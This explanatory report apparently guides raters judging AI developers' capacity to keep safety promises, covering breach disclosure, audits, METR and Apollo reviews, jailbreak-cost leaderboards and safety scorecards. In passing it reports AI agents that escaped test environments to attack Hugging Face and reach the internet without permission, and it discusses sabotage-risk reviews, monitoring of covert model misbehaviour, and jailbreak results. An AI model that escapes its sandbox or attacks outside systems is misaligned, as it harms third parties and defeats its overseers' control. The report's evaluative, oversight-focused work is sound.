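| Chance that it discloses a breach | 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
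| Chance that outsiders discover a breach, if they find 10% | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 |

The weak developer is two and a half times as likely to have a breach, but the chance of a disclosed breach is almost the same for both developers. If a rater initially thought a company was equally likely to be either kind, a disclosure would raise the chance that it was the capable one to only 0.16 ÷ 0.31, or about 52%. Silence is just as uninformative, because the chance of no disclosure is 0.84 for the capable developer and 0.85 for the weak one.

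A breach that outsiders discover is more informative because its disclosure doesn't depend on the developer's candour. Using the figures in the last row, the same rater would conclude that there was a 71% chance (0.05 ÷ 0.07) that the company was the weak one. This is one reason to record who discovered a breach. Hugging Face's discovery of the July attack should weigh more heavily against OpenAI than an incident that OpenAI found in its own records and reported. The calculation assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find either company's breaches, but in practice researchers and journalists look hardest at the best-known companies.

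By the same arithmetic, counts would be useful if both developers had to disclose 80% of their breaches. The chances of a disclosure would then be 0.16 and 0.40, so a rater could more easily identify the weak developer. Evidence about a company's disclosure habits therefore helps a rater interpret everything else it discloses. If the two counts in the complaint use the same definition, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it knew of. That fraction measures how open OpenAI was up to November, but it can't be used to compare OpenAI's total with any other company's.

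Disclosure habits can also change. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI firms often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework that favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. If OpenAI follows it, the number of incidents it reports should rise even if its security improves, so a rater shouldn't directly compare counts from before and after that date.

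Incident counts also depend on exposure, since a developer that runs many cybersecurity tests with capable models gives them more chances to escape than one that runs few. Dividing incidents by the number of tests would correct for this, but companies rarely publish that number.

### Whether ratings and past breaches predict later ones

Several companies sell security ratings, which grade an organisation on what is visible from the internet, such as badly configured servers or unwanted traffic from its network. An outside rater can look these up without the developer's cooperation, so they would be useful if they predicted breaches.

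There is some evidence that outside measurements can predict security incidents. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu et al., 2015) trained a model on 258 externally measurable features of organisations' networks and more than 1,000 incident reports. The model correctly identified 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that didn't. American government grants helped to pay for the work, but members of the team also founded a company that sold security scores. In 2022 Bitsight, a ratings company, and Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, reported that poorer results on Bitsight's measures were associated with more cybersecurity incidents. Both companies do business in cyber risk and benefit if customers trust the ratings.

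A 10% false alarm rate is a bigger problem when breaches are rare. If 5% of organisations have a reported breach in a given year, a model that catches 90% of them will flag 4.5% of all organisations correctly and 9.5% wrongly. Only about a third of those it flags will have a breach. Those predictions could help an insurer with thousands of customers, but they aren't much help to someone comparing nine AI developers.

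Research of this kind also relies on reported incidents, so it partly predicts which organisations report them. A past breach has the same weakness as a predictor, because a company that admitted one breach may be more likely to admit the next. The ratings cover internet-facing systems, so an outside scan wouldn't have shown the internal research environment where the agents that attacked Hugging Face started. A rater can treat a very poor rating as a reason to look more closely, but shouldn't count a good one as evidence that the weights are safe.

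### The White House commitments

Raters can also judge a developer by the promises it has missed. The most thorough public study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights.

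The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the White House text. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for documents the company had published about itself, dated up to the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and 0 if they didn't or if the search found nothing. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 363, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

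The 16 companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, and Apple scored 13%. Protection of model weights had the lowest average of the eight commitments, 17%, and eleven companies got zero on it. Its three indicators covered cybersecurity for the weights, an insider-threat programme, and limits on who can access the weights. Only Anthropic's documents mentioned an insider-risk programme.

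The other 15 may still have had such a programme. The companies had promised to protect the weights but not to publish how they did it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may stay silent for security reasons. OpenAI failed the insider-threat indicator, yet in October 2026 it described a security programme designed to handle insider risks. It may have built that programme after the study or had one all along, and a rater can't tell which from the zero.

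Some companies scored zero because the promise had little relevance to them. The paper notes that several signatories develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. On watermarking, however, companies that made no audio or images received full marks because the promise didn't apply to them, which helped raise the average to 92%. A rater who reuses the total scores will carry over both effects.

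The study therefore measures how much companies disclosed better than it measures what they could do, on which its evidence is weak. Its best evidence about ability is that at least one company passed each of the three indicators on weight security. Companies could clearly disclose something without giving away their defences, so a company that published nothing was probably unwilling to, or hadn't given it much thought.

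### Unable or unwilling?

When a developer misses a promise, a rater can ask whether similar companies kept it, whether the developer later did what it had promised without new people or technology, and what it would have had to spend or give up to keep the promise on time.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, another name for a system card. It published one in August, about six weeks later. Competitors usually publish theirs at launch, and xAI evidently could write one. The simplest explanation is that the company didn't want to delay the release. If it hadn't finished the tests, however, it may have had too few testers for its schedule, which would be a shortage of capacity. The later card can't settle this unless it dates the tests.

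A second example comes from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, which leaves eight signatories without one on its list. Z.ai, which had signed, told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it still had not published a framework.

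Writing a framework takes a few people and some outside advice, which G42 got from SaferAI. Nearly all of the eight developers without a framework could probably have written one. They may have given it low priority, worried about legal liability, or decided that their models weren't powerful enough to need one. None of these reasons is evidence of whether they could protect model weights, so a rater should record the missing framework as a broken promise without changing the capacity grade.

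Pledges to pause are harder to interpret. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer index said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to halt development at danger thresholds. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, but anyone can see the changes in the published texts.

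These companies can stop work on a model when they choose to, as OpenAI did on 25 July, and Anthropic has reported delaying its next training run. Dropping the pledge to pause therefore looks like unwillingness to be bound in advance. Dropping or weakening it can also be an indirect sign that a company doubts its capacity to deliver the safeguards. The pledge takes effect only if the required safeguards aren't ready, so a company that expects to miss the deadline has a strong reason to remove the pledge first.

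Some evidence supports these doubts. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was fully at SL3. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers, and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

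These reports don't settle the question for the example promise, protection from organised criminals. According to the newspaper, existing safeguards may work against criminals, but Rosen's judgement implies that some SL3 measures are missing. "At or below SL3" could also mean anything from nearly adequate to very weak security. Before changing a grade by much, a rater would want to know who made the assessments and which measures they found missing.

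Rosen also said better protection would require measures such as isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and less access for employees, which could slow the development of new models. If she is right, the companies could reach a higher level but would have to accept delays they have so far tried to avoid. A rater can reflect this by grading the same promise twice, once assuming that the developer will hold back its models until the safeguard is ready and once assuming that it will keep to its current schedule.

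## Weighing audits, reviews and outside tests

How much an audit, review or outside test adds to the developer's own claims depends on what the reviewers could check, how long they had, and whether the developer could change what they wrote.

### What a third party can attest to

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how developers in this industry body use outside assessors for three purposes. Assessors can check the developer's own work (confirmation), test the same claim by different methods (robustness), or provide extra expertise or staff (supplementation).

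| Purpose | What the third party does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation, by replication | Reruns the developer's own tests | A badly designed test, which misleads both times |
| Confirmation, by methodology review | Reads the test designs and asks whether they measure the right thing | Mistakes that only appear when someone runs the tests |
| Confirmation, by holistic review | Follows the developer's argument from evidence to conclusion | Evidence the developer left out |
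| Robustness | Applies its own methods, including attempts to break safeguards | Anything its methods don't reach |
| Supplementation | Does work the developer lacks the people or knowledge to do | Not meant as a check on the developer's claims |

Companies may call all of this "external testing", so a rater has to work out which kind took place. Supplementation can still count in a developer's favour, because the Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric gives credit for filling gaps in competence through partners, but it shouldn't count as an independent check. In November 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, began an assessment at OpenAI mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

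The Forum's report covers tests of models and their safeguards but not broader auditing, so the kinds of assessment its members describe mostly leave out staffing, budgets and the security of the training cluster.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In a January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. Each level gives the auditor all the access of the level below, plus more.

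| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model through its ordinary interface, with some filters switched off; an organisation chart, a list of key staff and written statements | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
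| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internals; safety cases, records of decisions, incidents and compute allocation; interviews across several teams | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and policies that staff don't follow in the areas examined | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
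| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company; short-notice inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice as of December 2025. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become practical in early to mid-2026, and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 with heavy investment. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

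An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, not how well the company performed. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. A rater also can't learn from the level which systems the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can protect its public service well and leave the storage for its model weights exposed, so an accurate audit of the service can still mislead readers about the company.

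For a rater judging whether a developer has the capacity to deliver its safeguards, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor sees an organisation chart but takes the company's word that the people on it do the work. An AAL-2 auditor can read compute allocation records and escalation logs, which a rater can't get from a certificate or a headcount. The compute records would probably have shown within one quarter that OpenAI's superalignment team wasn't getting its promised share. The escalation logs could have shown that on-call staff at OpenAI advised against stopping a test before the Hugging Face attack.

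### What the published reviews have covered

The longest public series of reviews is METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. Anthropic claimed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

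In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. METR was more critical two months later. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. When a reviewer publishes an unfavourable finding about a company it depends on for access, raters have some reason to believe the reviewer's favourable findings too.

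METR's autumn work went deeper, with about 11 weeks spent studying Anthropic's internal data and interviews with employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The work resembles AAL-2 in length and access, although METR looked at one question rather than the whole company.

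Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to report this, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

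METR's finding affects a rater's estimate of how long a developer has to build a safeguard. Suppose a rater used last year's pace to estimate that a developer would cross a threshold in 16 months. At twice that pace, the developer would cross it in eight months, while protection against organised criminals takes roughly 15 to 30 months to build. This is only a rough guide, because thresholds don't always depend on the well-specified tasks that METR measured.

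The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has probably had the deepest outside access to misuse safeguards on record. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI wrote that it gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI said this made it easier for the testers to find weaknesses.

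OpenAI is describing a test that the British institute ran. The company has the final say over what appears in its system cards, and it says some government findings stay private. Unless the institute publishes its own account, a rater should treat OpenAI's description as a self-report. The description is evidence that OpenAI was willing to let a skilled tester look closely, but not that the safeguards held.

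### Evidence that auditors' incentives matter

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, in which 233 randomly chosen plants moved to a new audit system and the other 240 kept the old one.

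Under the new system, the plants no longer picked their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which suggests that honest audits changed what the plants did.

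The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment, the random assignment or the repeat measurements. False reports could be less of a problem in AI audits, because an AI evaluator with a public reputation may have more to lose from one than a small firm that measures chimney smoke. They could also be more of a problem, because a technician can measure a chimney again, but nobody can easily recheck whether a safety argument is sound. The Gujarat result gives a rater good reason to ask about auditors' incentives before relying on their findings, but it doesn't mean that most AI audits are false.

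### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

A rater can investigate an evaluator's independence in three steps and record the answers next to the finding.

**Payment.** The rater should list fees, free access, shareholdings and any other business between the evaluator and the developer. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it model access and usage credits. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fee, but the joint business gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business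 with the developers they assess.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies whether they had commissioned tests from organisations with no financial or governance ties to them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said yes and described their evaluators' independence in answer to a follow-up question. OpenAI listed only the American and British government institutes and METR as having no financial ties. Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio appeared only on its list of evaluators with no governance ties. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which had tested the same model for jailbreaks, were on neither list. OpenAI may have left them out, so a rater should ask before assuming that a tie exists.

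Google DeepMind said it pays its evaluators and has measures to ensure that payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. A "yes" to the institute's first question therefore doesn't mean that every evaluator had no ties to the developer. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* points out. The rater should also find out who chose the evaluators' questions, the systems they examined and the people they could interview. For one of its assessments at OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities within a training run that the two sides have agreed on. That gives METR real freedom, but it won't learn much about other runs.

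Access to staff can be restricted too. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before talking in depth with employees the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

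Staff may be afraid to talk even when the rules allow it. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If the two are right, interviews at OpenAI will be less candid than their number would suggest.

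The rater should find out who writes the published text and what the company can remove from it. These terms vary widely, even between evaluators at the same company.

| Arrangement | Who publishes | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing in OpenAI's system cards | OpenAI | Decide the final content |
| Outside testing in Google DeepMind's model cards | Google DeepMind | Write the summary and decide the final content |
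| SecureBio at Anthropic | SecureBio, with approval | Refuse publication |
| METR's risk report on several developers, early 2026 | METR | Redact its own information, or withdraw from the exercise |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, autumn 2026 | METR | Redact non-public information, which METR may disclose |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo Research | Ask for redactions of confidential information; decline to confirm what staff said |

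METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that any participating company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. If companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

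Under an unusual term in its agreement, Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A rater should look for these refusals in the finished reports, because a refusal could point to a problem that the report can't describe.

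If a company paid for an outside assessment, chose its questions and approved its text, a rater can treat the result as close to a self-report that experts helped to write. A finding from METR's autumn assessment deserves more weight, because METR took no fee and could publish conclusions that Anthropic disliked. Most arrangements fall in between. In those cases, an unfavourable conclusion that remained after the company's review is usually more informative than a favourable one, since the company had more reason to resist it.

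### Tests that need no permission

In Gujarat, the technicians who repeated the auditors' measurements provided a check that the factories couldn't control. Anyone can run a similar check on a publicly available AI model. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, checked four leading models in July 2026, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the results.

FAR.AI built an automated tool from known kinds of jailbreak and ran several hundred thousand prompts seeking help with weapons and cyberattacks, under the same conditions for each model. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber, and calculated how much an attacker using its tool would spend to find one.

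| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for an attack that worked across every domain; $24 for cyber alone |

These are costs for a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI found that for some models, expert skill increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The prices also measure how hard an attack is to find with this tool, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out of the test.

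A low price is therefore much stronger evidence than a high one. Grok's $58 price shows that its safeguards failed in July. A price above $14,000 shows only that two models withstood one set of attacks, and a criminal group could easily spend more than that. So the leaderboard can disprove, but not confirm, that a developer has kept a promise to stop organised criminals from misusing its model.

The leaderboard helps raters judge a developer's capacity because it compares developers on the same task. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences exist, and other developers already run those defences in their products. Under the rubric, graders check whether anyone else has already done what a framework demands, and in this case others have. FAR.AI says that the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment, so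 a developer that starts late can't catch up in a few weeks.

FAR.AI concludes that weak security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is convincing for Google, which has plenty of money and engineers, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards may have been older than those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, since Gemini was already available in the spring and Fable 5 was released in June. For xAI, a shortage of staff to install and maintain known defences is at least as plausible an explanation. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, though they had only public material because xAI didn't return the survey.

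Raters should check FAR.AI's ties to developers as they would any other tester's. FAR.AI had tested an earlier OpenAI model for jailbreaks with OpenAI's cooperation, and an OpenAI model is now one of the two strongest on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Such ties matter less here than in a private audit because other researchers can test the same public models, but they can't exactly repeat FAR.AI's work without the attacks it holds back.

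A developer has some control even over public testing, since it may close the accounts of people who attack its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who test in good faith.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear. If xAI's next model costs a hundred times more to break, raters will know that the company can repair its safeguards and roughly how long it takes. If the next model also costs under $100 to break, that would be stronger evidence of a lasting problem than the first result, because xAI has now had a public warning. Raters would learn little from either result about weight security or about models that a company uses only internally.

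### Audits that developers have promised

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests can also come too late to catch problems before the company uses the model itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many OpenAI teams had begun using its latest model before external safety tests finished.

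In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month, leaders of major developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

By December both companies had started. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

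Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the highest, and the others get less access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. A rater who reads that Anthropic has "embedded evaluators" should find out which tier each one is in.

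OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Planned length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitoring works | Two assessments |
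| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Ongoing |

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, which has looser terms. A rater can record that OpenAI has plausibly started to meet the accord but hasn't yet met the pledge. The shortfall is weak evidence about OpenAI's capacity to provide that access, since Anthropic gave one evaluator broader access a month earlier and OpenAI could presumably issue six more laptops.

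The first results will take time. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement on 16 November, its work will end in mid-March 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* came out three days before OpenAI's announcement, so its six weeks would end around the turn of the year if they began then. According to McCandlish, METR's November reports on Anthropic came from an earlier project, separate from the embedding programme. Until the new reports appear, a rater can give credit for access granted, but not for findings about the safeguards.

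### Whether the law will require audits

California's Senate Bill 53, already in force, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to commission an audit.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 and California's Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 could change how audits work. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence, and SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies that check developers' safety practices. Neither California bill, as introduced, would have required developers to hire an auditor.

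Legislators can add or remove an audit duty late in the process, so a rater should read the current text of all three bills on the legislatures' websites. The rater should record whether the governor has signed each bill, which developers it covers, when any audit duty begins, and who picks and pays the auditor. Without a signed law and a start date, a rater shouldn't assume an audit will take place.

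The announced assessments provide little evidence about the example promise, protecting weights from organised criminals. METR and Apollo are studying how models behave and whether monitoring catches misbehaviour, and SecureBio is reviewing biological and chemical risks. Better monitoring could also help catch an intruder, but none of these projects is designed to test whether a criminal group could copy the weights. A developer could therefore host several respected evaluators and still leave a rater with no outside evidence about its weight security.

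## How published scorecards treat missing information

Published scorecards already cover most of the leading AI developers. Before using these grades, a rater needs to know how the graders handled missing information, because a D can mean that a company's safeguards are poor or only that it published little. In the two scorecards closest to this subject, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings, companies usually lose marks for not disclosing information. Neither includes a grade for a company's capacity to deliver its promised safeguards.

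### How the AI Safety Index works

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute chose the companies mainly for the strength of their models, using a ranking from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Staff collected evidence published up to 3 June 2026, such as system cards, policies, research papers and news reports, and also used answers to a 35-question survey they had sent out in April. Five of the nine companies answered. xAI did not, the first time it had failed to return the survey.

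Seven reviewers, most of them academics, graded the evidence in the domains that matched their expertise. Each reviewer gave every company one letter per domain, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute defined each grade in absolute terms but let reviewers decide how much each indicator should count. It averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, even though information sharing has ten indicators and safety frameworks has four.

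| Company | Answered the survey | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F |

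The numerical scores are safer to quote than the overall letter grades, because the institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its results table and a C+ in its text. Readers also can't see how much the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A domain score of 1.5 could mean that every reviewer gave the company between a D+ and a C-, or that half gave it a B and half an F.

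The institute writes that it cannot assess what companies spend on cybersecurity to protect model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cyber risks of their own models, but a developer could test a model's hacking skills thoroughly and still store the weights badly. The institute also writes that it can't verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Since companies control what they disclose, it finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

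The grades can also be out of date by the time readers see them. The Future of Life Institute notes on the index's web page that the evidence stops at 3 June. By then, staff at OpenAI had seen agents reaching the internet without permission, and Anthropic had been running misconfigured tests since April. Outsiders learned of both only later, so the reviewers had no way of knowing that anything was missing. The institute publishes two editions a year, so a rater should check for a newer one.

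### How the reviewers graded silence

The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F in risk assessment, which covers the tests a company has carried out, explaining that they offered "little to no substance to assess". The published table has a letter in every cell, so a reader can't tell from it whether a grade reflects evidence of poor testing or a lack of evidence.

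In the safety frameworks domain, publishing a framework can make little difference to a company's grade. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework, but they received some credit for signing voluntary commitments. Reviewers also raised Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly for having dedicated safety teams. Both got a D-, a third of a letter below xAI, which has a framework. The credit for safety teams is one of the few places where the index rewards anything like capacity, but the evidence is thin because Z.ai's survey answer gave only a minimum headcount and Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey.

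In governance, the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The institute accepts that a lack of reports neither demonstrates strong accountability nor documents a failure, but all three companies got an F.

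Scorecards can also treat missing information as a finding. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and the institute's first recommendation to the company is to build a substantial one. That may be good advice, but a company with a safety team it hasn't described would receive the same recommendation. A rater who copied the recommendation into a capacity assessment would record a staff shortage that nobody has observed.

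OpenAI, by contrast, may have lost marks for being candid. It was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use of its models, saying that the tests finished after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. No other company received that recommendation, although the others may well do the same or worse. Nobody can tell how much this disclosure affected OpenAI's grade, which was still near the top in that domain.

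The institute tried to account for the different regulations Chinese companies face. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law, which requires developers to file their algorithms with the authorities and undergo security assessments before release. It also suggested that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators have different expectations. This helps reviewers interpret a missing policy, but it doesn't show what any particular company has done.

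### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI grades only the text of a company's framework and does not use a survey. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, gave each company a mark from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 marks. One researcher scored each part, and two more checked the results for consistency. SaferAI's 2024 ratings also counted system cards and research papers. SaferAI later dropped them because companies differ widely in how much they publish, and because a paper may describe a single experiment instead of a lasting practice.

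A company gets 0% on any criterion its framework doesn't mention. The scoring guide describes this as no evidence that the company has considered the matter. The framework contains no such evidence, but readers can easily assume that none exists elsewhere in the company. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best text on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 51%.

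Microsoft got the highest mark for internal audit by stating in one sentence that its framework falls under the company's general procedures, including independent internal audit. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia got 0%, although large listed companies like these normally have internal auditors. Their auditors may never have looked at AI risks, or the companies may have seen no need to mention the auditors in their frameworks.

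Amazon's 74% for protecting model weights shows how much description counts. It combines two marks, 90% for defining the security measures precisely and 50% for evidence that they are sufficient, with weights of 60% and 40%:

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 54 + 20 = 74

If a company's mark for outside verification is higher than its combined mark, SaferAI uses the verification mark instead. Amazon got 0% for outside verification, but this did not lower its score. No company got more than 25%, which Anthropic and OpenAI earned by referring to planned or required security audits. The highest score for security therefore rests on the company's own description. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and may well deserve a high mark for security, but a rater would have to establish that from other evidence, such as its government authorisations.

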